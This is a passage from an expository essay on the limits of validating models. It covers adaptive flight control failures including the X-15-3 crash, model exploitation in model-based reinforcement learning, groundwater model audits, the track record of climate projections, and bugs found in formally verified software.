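In real machines, structures flex, sensors lag and signals take time to travel. Engineers who model the slow, dominant motion usually leave out these faster effects. The stability proofs of the late 1970s assumed that the designer knew the plant's order, roughly the number of separate rates at which it can respond. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues examined what happens when this assumption is false.

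Their simulated plant had one slow pole, which the adaptive controller's model included, and two poles about fifteen times as fast, which the model omitted. With a constant target of 0.3 and a sinusoidal disturbance of amplitude 5.59 millionths added to the output, the loop became unstable. With a target of zero and a constant disturbance of three millionths, the output seemed settled for a long time, but a controller parameter kept growing until the loop became unstable.

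The controller's parameters grow because the update rule changes each one at a rate proportional to the product of two signals, the tracking error and another signal in the loop. An oscillating disturbance enters both signals, so their product includes the square of the disturbance, which is never negative. These small contributions add up instead of cancelling, and the parameters drift. The loop would be stable at any corrective feedback gain if the plant had only its slow pole, but the plant's two fast poles make the loop unstable once the gain exceeds about 17.

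Rohrs and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms they examined could be "used with confidence" in practice. Anderson objects that the counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms", and he treats it as one of several failures that theorists can explain and remedy. Some of the 1982 results support him. The loop became unstable when the target included a wave at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant delays a wave by half a cycle, but it settled with a slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second. The instability with these targets therefore depended on exciting the plant at frequencies where the model was least accurate. The results for disturbances are harder to dismiss, because designers do not choose their disturbances and the simulated loops failed at every disturbance frequency tried.

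Later work supported Anderson's view. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, theorists found two broad kinds of remedy during the 1980s. They could keep the commands varied enough for the identifier to go on learning, or they could modify the update rule, for example by limiting how far the parameters may move. But the designer has to choose that limit, and the choice depends on how strong the feedback can be before the unmodelled dynamics matter. The original proofs were correct, but their guarantees depended on a condition that no physical plant meets.

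### A model that is good for some controllers only

Anderson concludes more generally that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. The table illustrates this with the 1982 plant, comparing the one-pole model's predictions at three strengths of feedback with the behavior of the full three-pole plant.

| Feedback gain | Model with one pole | Plant with three poles |
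|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | deviations shrink at a rate of 1.2 | deviations shrink at a rate of 1.24 |
| 10 | deviations shrink at a rate of 21 | deviations oscillate and shrink at a rate of 1.6 |
| 20 | deviations shrink at a rate of 41 | deviations oscillate and grow at a rate of 0.5 |

An engineer who ran the plant for a year with a gain of 0.1 would have excellent evidence for the model, but only in that context of use. A design rule that relied on this evidence might set the gain to 20 to make the loop faster, and the machine would shake itself apart.

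In ordinary control engineering, people can validate a model for the one controller they intend to install. Every time an adaptive controller updates itself, it changes the context in which the model is used. The obvious precaution is to change the controller in small steps and collect fresh data after each one, so that the validation data always come from a controller similar to the current one. This makes validation ongoing and slows down the adaptation the controller was designed for.

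### The crash of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to have any effect. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller from Honeywell, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its gain in each axis until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the loop was on the verge of instability, and then held the gain near that level. It contained no equations for the aircraft's aerodynamics, which NASA counted as an advantage. But it relied on an assumption about the aircraft, that a higher gain was safe if there was little oscillation in a certain band of frequencies.

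The MH-96 flew 65 times, and NASA considered it superior to the fixed controllers of the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. The flights also showed where the assumption failed. Electrical noise and abrupt pilot commands could resemble an oscillation, which lowered the gain when the pilot needed it. Large commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain rose further when it was already too high. On two flights the aircraft became briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all of their movement.

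On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound, and came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces to their limits and back at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed.

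The adaptive controller was one cause among several. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations, and think the oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control. They also think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. According to a NASA feature on the accident (2015), engineers had accepted the experiment for all flight conditions after flying it without trouble at lower altitudes. But its motor contained a high-voltage part that arced in thin air. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. A single fatal accident is a good record, though few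 crewed vehicles have carried such controllers.

Four decades after the crash, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and went into a spin, much as the real one had, but it did not recover from the spin as the real one did under Adams. When they replaced the MH-96 with a controller that had a proof of stability, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. They wrote that with such controllers, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights "would have been performed safely, without incident".

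The simulation does not support such a broad claim. The new controller is designed to handle surfaces that lose effectiveness and surfaces that reach the limit of their travel, and the simulated failure consisted of only those two problems. Its designer must also know in which direction each surface acts, much as the designer of the two-parameter plant had to know the sign of b. The simulation left out the misleading instruments, the overloaded pilot and the reassuring messages from the ground. It is good evidence that the modern controller copes better with a damaged control surface, but the prediction about 200 flights omits the condition on which the controller's guarantee depends. A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), frames the question more carefully, as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios.

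NASA's reviewers explained the MH-96's final oscillation with describing functions, a mathematical approximation for nonlinear loops that engineers already had in the 1960s. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, said that designers who relied only on simulation "may not have found this case". For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA chose a more modest kind of adaptation. A fixed controller provides most of the control, and an adaptive part tied directly to the classical stability margins raises or lowers its gain. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 aircraft that flew more than 100 trajectories imitating the rocket's.

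### Planners that favour the model's mistakes

Model-based reinforcement learning combines a learner and a planner in a similar way. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximize reward. In the model-based kind, the agent learns a model from the results of its past actions, then tries out plans inside it. Researchers call these models world models, but most are neural networks. People can inspect a network's predictions but cannot read off the rules behind them, so these networks are not explicit world models in the sense defined earlier. The consequences of optimizing with an imperfect model are much the same for both kinds of model.

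A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the search favors both kinds. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring plan will look about 2.5 better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the figure is about 3.9, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate larger. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes using preferences to repair such models, calls this effect model exploitation and traces the idea to papers from 2018 and 2019.

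This is worse than bursting in one respect. The estimates in the two-parameter plant drifted to a dangerous value, whereas a planner searches thousands of options and systematically selects those whose results the model overestimates. A model may have a very small average error over the training data and still be badly wrong about the few plans that the search selects.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether an imperfect model can be safe to optimize against. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies, or ways of choosing actions, in the opposite order from their ranking in the real environment. In the two-parameter plant, for example, the model with both estimates at −0.5 ranks the unstable controller above the correct one. The paper proves that if the agent can choose any policy, including those that change over time, every imperfect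 model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies are equally good. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety either.

The theorem is less damning than it sounds, because it counts a single reversed pair of policies as exploitation, however small the difference between them and however unlikely anyone is to choose either. The paper's weaker definition matters more in practice because it ignores reversals below a chosen size. Under that definition, the paper derives a safe horizon, a number of steps within which planning with the model cannot go wrong by more than the chosen amount.

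### How small errors grow along a plan

The horizon matters because a model that predicts one step at a time has to use its own predictions as input. Let ε be the largest error that the model makes in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which the real environment drives two nearby states apart in a step. After k steps the model's state differs from the real one by some amount e. At the next step the environment can stretch this difference to Le, and the model adds a new error of at most ε. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this reasoning to prove that after k steps the error is at most

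ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With an error of 0.01 per step and a plan of 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 if L is 0.9, 0.5 if L is 1, and 11.6 if L is 1.1. Whether a one percent error is harmless therefore depends mostly on the environment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error as a central problem and describes it as especially acute where objects touch or collide, because a tiny error in the timing of a contact can change the rest of the trajectory.

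The proof assumes that the one-step error stays within ε for every state and action along the plan. But developers measure this error on recorded data, and the planner may leave the region those data cover. An agent that learns while acting needs an accurate model only where it will go, but it uses that same model to decide where to go.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured the resulting optimism in several planners that used models trained on recorded data. The tasks included steering a simulated robot to a goal. For each executed plan, the researchers subtracted the actual reward from the predicted reward. On average, the planners overestimated the reward by 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans, 2.20 to 2.44 with 20-step plans, and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans.

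Most of this optimism could come from the planner's estimate of later reward rather than from its model of the environment. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead adds an estimate of all the reward that will come after those steps, and the method used here deliberately sets that estimate high. The estimate counts for less in longer plans. The experiment's rule for leaving out the ends of episodes implies a discount of about one percent per step, so the estimate's weight falls from about 0.90 at 10 steps to 0.74 at 30. If the estimate were equally inflated at every horizon and caused all of the optimism, the gap would have shrunk by almost a fifth. But it grew by about a sixth, which suggests that the planners were also reaching predicted states that the model made too attractive. The comparison is rough because the figures for 10 steps come from a larger collection of models.

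The experiment also tested whether planners that follow the model's gradients exploit its errors more than planners that sample random variations. The evidence was mixed. The planner that used only gradients was the least optimistic at 10 steps and the most optimistic at 20 and 30, while a combination of the two methods was no worse than sampling alone. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual reward when an agent swung up a simulated two-link pendulum, which it attributes to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step. Each new plan starts from a fresh observation, so the errors of the previous plan do not carry over.

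### Short plans, several models and penalties for doubt

The standard remedies date from before 2022. The simplest is to keep imagined plans short. Another is to train an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random settings, and to treat disagreement among them as a sign that the data do not determine the answer. A third is to penalize plans that rely on uncertain predictions. According to *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), two methods from 2020 penalize uncertainty differently: MOReL discourages the agent from entering uncertain regions, while MOPO subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty from the predicted reward. Both resemble robust control with an uncertainty set, because the agent prepares for models less favourable than the most likely one.

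*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows how penalizing disagreement between models can keep an agent from finding a better action. In its example, an agent can choose between two slot machines, but all its recorded data come from the first, which pays out half the time. The models in its ensemble make similar predictions about the first machine and widely different ones about the second. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second pays out every time. An agent without a penalty tries the second machine for a while and then keeps to whichever is better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. This is clearly the right policy for a slot machine, but the penalty is easier to defend for an aircraft, because the pilot may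 not survive a bad trial.

The same paper also casts doubt on short plans. The estimate of later reward is often the most inflated part of a prediction. With a discount of one percent per step, that estimate keeps 95 percent of its weight after 5 steps but only 13 percent after 200. Ni and colleagues therefore let imagined plans run longer, usually for 64 to 512 steps, and cut them off where the ensemble's disagreement exceeded a threshold instead of after a fixed number of steps. On 33 standard datasets, their agent did about as well overall as the leading cautious methods and set new records on 7.

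Another approach is to stop feeding the model its own predictions at every step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that errors compounded severely in models that predict one step at a time, even over horizons of only one to five steps. Agents that used a model designed for longer stretches performed 44 percent better.

As of late 2026, researchers can keep model exploitation small on many simulated tasks, but they have no general way to know in advance whether it will be small on a new one. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system using a world model is safe. Developers also have to test the model together with the planner that uses it.

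Ensembles would have helped with bursting. A model with both estimates at 1 and another with both at −0.5 make the same prediction for steady running but different predictions for a rise in voltage, and this difference is visible before anyone tests the motor. Ensembles would not have helped with the fast dynamics in the 1982 counterexample. Suppose a team fits ten single-pole models to data recorded at a feedback gain of 0.1. All ten will wrongly predict that a gain of 20 is safe, because none can represent the missing poles. Disagreement within a family of models can show that the data do not determine a parameter, but not that the whole family lacks something. The team needs to test the real plant to discover that, though a cautious trial is enough. At a gain of 5, the models predict that deviations will shrink at a rate of 11, but in the plant they shrink at a rate of about 3. The loop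 is still far from the gain of 17 at which it becomes unstable.

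## Groundwater models compared with what later happened

Hydrologists often can't test a doubtful model with a cautious trial on the real system, as control engineers usually can, because water and pollutants may take decades or centuries to move through the ground. They have argued more openly than most scientists about whether a model can be validated at all. Some have also compared old forecasts with what later happened.

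A groundwater model computes the water level throughout an aquifer, a body of sand or rock that holds water, and uses those levels to compute the direction and speed of flow. The modeller divides the ground into cells, which may be metres or kilometres across, and applies two rules to each. The first, mass balance, is that water entering a cell must either leave it or stay in storage. The second, Darcy's law, is that water flows at a rate proportional to the slope of the water level and to how easily the ground lets water through. This is an explicit world model because anyone can read its equations.

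Groundwater models require values for how easily the ground passes water throughout an area, but hydrologists know these values only at a few drill holes. They therefore calibrate the models, which means adjusting the unknown values until the computed water levels match the levels measured in wells.

Regulators wanted forecasts that only groundwater models could supply. In the late 1980s, a Nevada county and a private company planned to pipe groundwater from Honey Lake Valley to the growing cities of Reno and Sparks. According to *The Application of Ground-Water Flow Models as Predictive Tools* (Slosson and Mayo, 1992), the plan's supporters and the US Geological Survey (USGS) both presented models of the valley to the state engineer who had to judge the plan. Forecasts for nuclear waste are even harder to check. If a high-level waste repository leaked, it would take many millennia to find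 out whether a model had correctly predicted the spread of radioactive material, according to *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry* (Nordstrom, 2012).

### Two models that fit every well

Calibration can succeed perfectly and still leave the important question open. Imagine a uniform layer of sand, 50 metres thick, under a strip of land that slopes 2,000 metres from a ridge to a river. Rain soaks in evenly at a rate R, called the recharge, and all of it drains to the river. At a distance x from the ridge, the flow through each metre of width is Rx. Darcy's law makes this flow equal to T times the slope of the water level, where T, the transmissivity, describes how easily the whole layer passes water. Adding up the slope from x to the river, at distance L, gives the height of the water above the river:

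h(x) = R(L² − x²) / 2T

With a recharge of 0.1 metres a year and a transmissivity of 40,000 square metres a year, the water under the ridge stands 5 metres above the river. Doubling both numbers leaves the water level unchanged there and everywhere else along the strip, so water levels measured in wells could not show which of the two models is right, however many wells there were.

A pollutant travels with the water, whose speed is Rx/(nb), where b is the thickness of the layer and n the share of it that consists of connected pores, here 0.2. The time it takes to reach the river is

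t = (nb/R) ln(L/x)

The travel time from halfway down the slope is 69 years in the first model and 35 in the second. A regulator who requires at least 50 years would license a waste site there under the first model and refuse it under the second. If a row of new wells along the ridge takes 50 cubic metres a year from each metre of the strip's width, the water level at the ridge eventually falls by 2.5 metres in the first model and 1.25 in the second.

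The adaptive controller in the bursting example had the same difficulty, since steady running revealed only the ratio of two numbers. Here too, a different kind of measurement distinguishes the two models. The river gains 200 cubic metres of water a year per metre of bank in the first model and 400 in the second, a difference hydrologists might be able to measure within a few seasons. Testing the behaviour directly would require releasing a tracer and waiting at least 35 years. In this example, validating the model is far easier than checking the behaviour, and hydrologists can work out what to measure from the equations.

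But the example assumes that the layer is uniform. If a buried channel of gravel runs down to the river, some of the pollutant may arrive within a few years, and the total flow into the river would not reveal the channel. Hydrologists call the picture of layers, boundaries and processes the conceptual model. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, warns that modellers can often calibrate a wrong conceptual model adequately. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, add that calibration may then give the parameters false values that compensate for the error. These values do the most harm when the forecast covers a longer period than the calibration data or predicts a different kind of quantity.

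A classroom exercise from 1988 suggests that a well-calibrated model may still forecast poorly. Graduate students calibrated models of an aquifer, many of whose properties were known, and forecast the water levels in pumping wells after a change to a river. *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years* (2019) reports that the quality of a model's forecast was unrelated to how well the student had calibrated it.

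### The dispute over the word "valid"

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, used three case histories to argue that calibration gives no unique answer and that validation is "a futile objective". They followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. Roy Smith and Doyle reached the same conclusion about control models that year. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, put more weight on the audience, writing that the public takes "valid" to mean correct, whatever caveats modellers attach. In a notice about the paper, *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the USGS called it essential to keep a "proper perspective" on the validity and uncertainty of models.

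In the best-known statement of the case, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify a model of nature, in the everyday sense of showing that it is true. Proof works in closed systems such as mathematics, where the premises are fixed and complete, but an aquifer is an open system. Its properties vary from place to place, and hydrologists measure them on a smaller scale than the model's cells. Knowing them all would require digging up the whole region. The measurements also depend on assumptions about instruments and chemistry.

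If a model's output disagrees with the data, something is wrong, though it may be hard to find out what. It is a logical fallacy to conclude that a model is true because its output matches the data. The model may be right, but a different model might fit equally well, or two errors might cancel. Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of degrees of confirmation, which increase with the number and variety of successful tests. They write that showing a model to represent the real processes accurately is "not even a theoretical possibility", a phrase that James Fetzer, whom they cite, had used about verifying programs.

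Oreskes and colleagues' argument that models of natural systems can't be verified is logically sound, but they accept that it applies to every scientific claim, so it doesn't help a regulator tell a well-confirmed model from a poor one. Their criticism of modelling practice is more useful. Many modellers calibrated a model on one part of their data and "verified" it on the rest. The model usually fit the second part badly, so they adjusted it again, which turned the second part into calibration data too. Oreskes and colleagues suggest that the accurate label for such a model is "forced empirical adequacy".

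Ghislain de Marsily and two co-authors replied in 1992 that nobody seriously doubts the conservation of mass, and that Darcy's law rarely fails by enough to matter. The uncertain parts are the parameters and the geometry of the layers. Testing these against data the modeller has not yet used increases confidence, and de Marsily's group wanted only "engineering confidence". Andréassian (2023) reviews the dispute in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* and quotes a 1996 definition by Jens Christian Refsgaard and a co-author. By that definition, modellers validate a model for one site by showing that its errors outside the calibration period stay within acceptable limits. The ecologist Rykiel (1996) wrote that validation means a model is "acceptable for its intended use". The same idea underlies the "context of use", which medical regulators later made a formal rule.

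Oreskes and colleagues had already asked who decides what is acceptable. A model meant to show that a waste site complies with the regulations can be adequate for that purpose even if the regulations are inadequate. If a model misses the required accuracy, its owners can propose a looser requirement. Modellers also don't always state the purpose. Enemark and colleagues reviewed 59 studies that compared alternative conceptual models, and only 33 stated an objective in the introduction.

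The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest, since Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that checking old predictions was useful, and de Marsily's group claimed no certainty. Fitness for purpose is the better standard wherever people can observe the performance they care about. They cannot observe that performance for a repository, so they have to judge whether the model includes the right processes, and a good fit to past water levels is weak evidence of that. Andréassian recommends judging predictive and explanatory power separately, because a model may pass on one and fail on the other.

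In 1986 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš had proposed four stricter tests, of increasing difficulty. In the first, a modeller calibrates a model on one period and predicts another. In the second, the modeller transfers the model to a neighbouring river basin. The third test involves calibrating on wet years and predicting dry ones, and the fourth involves changing both the basin and the climate. Many years later, Klemeš told Andréassian that he had expected modellers to avoid the tests because they "know only too well that they would not pass".

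### Old forecasts and later measurements

A post-audit compares a model's forecast with later measurements. *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* (Konikow, 1986) describes a post-audit of a model of two river basins in central Arizona. The modeller had calibrated it on about 40 years of data, from 1923 to 1964, and used it to forecast the change in water levels from 1965 to 1974. In 77 wells, the forecast changes correlated poorly with the measured ones. On average the model overestimated the decline by 73 feet, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet.

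The modeller had assumed far more pumping than took place, which was enough to account for the average error without any fault in the hydrology. But the wells with the largest errors were not those with the least accurate pumping assumptions, so something else was probably wrong too. Konikow suggests that the model erred by treating a three-dimensional aquifer as flat or by ignoring the sinking of the land as water was removed.

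USGS's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time* reports that a 1965 model of the Blue River Basin in Nebraska predicted groundwater declines by 1982 of roughly the right size, but only because two errors cancelled. Farmers pumped much more water than the modeller expected, and the model understated both the water stored in the aquifer and the water that wells draw from other sources, such as streams. With the true pumping, the model would have predicted declines much larger than the measured ones. Oreskes and colleagues warned that errors could cancel in this way. The modeller had calibrated the model when farmers pumped little, and processes that hardly matter under light pumping can dominate under heavy pumping. The USGS describes this as a common finding of post-audits.

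The error can also come from the conceptual model. According to *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota*, a model predicted that leakage from an aquifer above would replace 98 to 99 percent of the water pumped from the Sundre aquifer. The true share was 33 percent. Between 1976 and 1998, water levels in the observation wells fell by more than 44 feet on average.

Results like these were common in the early audits. Oreskes and colleagues cite a 1992 review of five audits, in which no model had predicted the future accurately. A later Danish study is more encouraging. Engineers building a motorway at Silkeborg had used a model to predict how much water they would have to pump out to lower the shallow water table. *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* (2023) found that the prediction was close to the volume they pumped, although the original model's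 uncertainty estimate was too low.

The Silkeborg model succeeded even though calibration left some of its parameters almost completely undetermined. *Post Audit of Groundwater Model Predictions under Changing Conditions* tabulates a calibration in which the 95 percent limits on how easily water passes vertically through one sand layer are more than 80 orders of magnitude apart. The limits for horizontal flow through the same layer differ by only a factor of three. The pumped volume probably depended mainly on the horizontal value. The same model would have provided almost no basis for predicting how fast a pollutant would sink through the sand.

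### How often the conceptual model was wrong

In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) estimated that a "surprise," which he defined as new data that make the prevailing conceptual model invalid, occurs in 20 to 30 percent of model analyses.

Bredehoeft based the figure on what he describes as "limited empirical data". His references include the Arizona and Nebraska audits, and hydrologists don't choose models for auditing at random. Dramatic failures are more likely to be published, which would make the figure too high. But wrong models don't count as surprises unless someone collects new data and rechecks them, which would make it too low. Even a random sample would have to be large to give a precise answer. If 8 out of 30 randomly chosen models had produced surprises, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percent. According to the Danish study, few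 people had gone back to check old predictions even by 2023.

Even so, this is one of the few estimates of the chance that a model's basic concept is wrong, and it is far higher than the one in a thousand used in the earlier example of a proved system. If the chance of a wrong model in that example were one in four, the proof would reduce the risk only fourfold instead of a thousandfold. A surprise is not necessarily a disaster, and Bredehoeft does not think the problem makes models unusable. He recommends collecting as many different kinds of data as possible and staying willing to change the concept.

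Enemark and colleagues favour using several rival conceptual models and discarding those that new data contradict. This makes surprises less likely, but like the ensembles of single-pole models, it can't reveal a gravel channel that is missing from every model.

### Climate projections since 1970

Climate models also describe an open system, so by the reasoning of Oreskes and colleagues nobody can verify them either. Their forecasts of global temperature have nevertheless held up well. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched the literature for early projections and compared 17 of them, published between 1970 and 2001, with temperatures up to 2017 at the latest. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 percent range for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent,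 four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because the assumed future emissions were wrong. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming in each projection and in the observed record by the change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre. They then multiplied each result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to get the implied warming per doubling. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

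The middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to Congress, predicted about 54 percent too much warming. But its forcing also grew 27 percent faster than the actual forcing. Correcting for that difference reduces the excess warming to about a fifth, which is within the uncertainty of the data.

The correction did not help every model. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Hansen's middle scenario rose from 0.48 to 0.79, but a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Mitchell's model and several others from the 1970s were too sensitive because they ignored the time the oceans take to warm. Their forcing was too low because they left out every influence except carbon dioxide. These errors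 cancelled, much as they did in Nebraska. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, took the overall record as a sign that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That is fair for the later projections, but the good temperature forecasts of the early 1970s were partly luck.

Climate projections did better partly because a global average, which smooths out regional errors, is easier to predict than the water level in particular wells. In Arizona, the wrong pumping figures explained the average error but not its pattern. If Konikow had corrected those figures and checked only the average error, the model might have seemed reasonably accurate too.

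Aquifers are also harder to observe than the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a few stations can track it, while a channel of gravel may lie unnoticed between two drill holes. Global temperature has so far risen roughly in proportion to forcing, which has grown fairly steadily, so climate models mostly had to predict the continuation of an existing trend. Heavy pumping, however, can change which processes control an aquifer. Using the actual pumping made the Nebraska forecast worse, whereas using the actual forcing brought Hansen's forecast close to the observed warming.

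The comparison of success rates is not quite fair, because Hausfather and colleagues applied fixed criteria to a whole literature, while hydrologists audited whichever models interested them. Accurate averages also don't show that a climate model can forecast rainfall in one valley, which is closer to what groundwater modellers attempt. The corrected figures support a conditional forecast of how much the world will warm for a given forcing. Hansen's middle scenario would have led anyone planning coastal defences around it to expect too much warming by 2017. But his model was about right on the warming per unit of forcing, which is what a government deciding how much to emit needed to know.

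## Faults found in software that had been proved correct

Software is the best place to see what kinds of fault remain after a proof. A tester can run a proved program millions of times in a week and count the failures, whereas a hydrologist may wait decades to learn that a model was wrong. Researchers have tested several proved programs this way.

A verified system has four main parts: the code, its specification, a proof checker and a set of assumptions about everything the code relies on, such as software libraries, the operating system, the processor and the network. The proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The assumptions are the system's explicit world model. In computer science, the "trusted computing base" is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean anything, which is roughly the whole system apart from the proved code.

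Proved code usually interacts with the outside world through a shim layer, a thin layer of unproved code that sends messages and writes files. The proof depends on assumptions about how the shim behaves, so a bug in the shim is also an error in the model.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which each keep copies of the same data on several computers. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can be delayed, duplicated or lost, and any machine can crash at any time.

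The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. They read the code and the specifications, wrote tests, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
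| Shim layer | 11 | Most made servers crash or hang, and some caused lost data or wrong results |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could make the tools report a wrong program as verified, and one stopped the prover from running |
| Specification | 2 | A wrong program could pass verification |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

The protocols, the rules by which the machines agree on the state of the data, are the hardest part to program. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are mostly far larger and have many more users. The warning applies to the protocol bugs too, because LogCabin, the only unverified system about the same size as the prototypes, had just one that year. The long, deliberate search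 for protocol bugs is better evidence that the proofs worked.

One of Chapar's bugs shows how a false assumption becomes a failure. Chapar is supposed to guarantee causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. If one user answers another's question, for example, nobody should see the answer without the question. The proof depended on a reliable network. But the shim sent updates between servers using UDP, an internet protocol that can lose a packet or deliver it twice. The failure then takes five steps:

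1. Client A stores the value "NA" under the name "key" and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B, on another server, reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
3. A third server receives all these updates and applies them in the right order.
4. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update. The third server checks that it has already applied everything that update depends on. It has, so it stores "NA" again and overwrites "Request".
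5. Client C reads from the third server and finds "Reply", but no request.

The check in step 4 is sufficient if the network never repeats a message. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds whenever the network has the properties they had stated, which is a clear example of a conditional guarantee. They suggested several repairs, including dropping UDP.

IronFleet had a bug in its specification. Its code recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the property they had set out to prove did not include this requirement. Even so, a banking program that met such a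 specification could process a customer's withdrawal twice.

In IronFleet, the program that managed the verification stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message. It therefore missed a later message that the prover had crashed, and reported success even for a program asserting that false is true. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it was packaged with incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the core of any proof checker, though they weren't looking for them there.

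### Ordinary compilers and CompCert

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was faulty.

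In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two leading open-source compilers. About three quarters of the GCC bugs they could place, and nearly half of the LLVM ones, were in the middle end, the part that rewrites a program to make it run faster.

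CompCert, the one verified compiler in the study, also had faults, but in different places. Six were in its front end, the part that reads the C program, which the proof did not cover. One of these affected a check of whether −1 is at most a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's code evaluated it as false. Two more faults came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the rule that a certain number in an instruction must fit into 16 bits, so CompCert produced instructions that do not exist. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them, so they did no harm.

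Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every compiler they tested except CompCert. CompCert's main developer responded to their bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which the researchers could find no mistranslations with Csmith, after about six years of processor time. Csmith did not generate programs with decimal arithmetic, text strings or several other common features, so the result does not cover those features.

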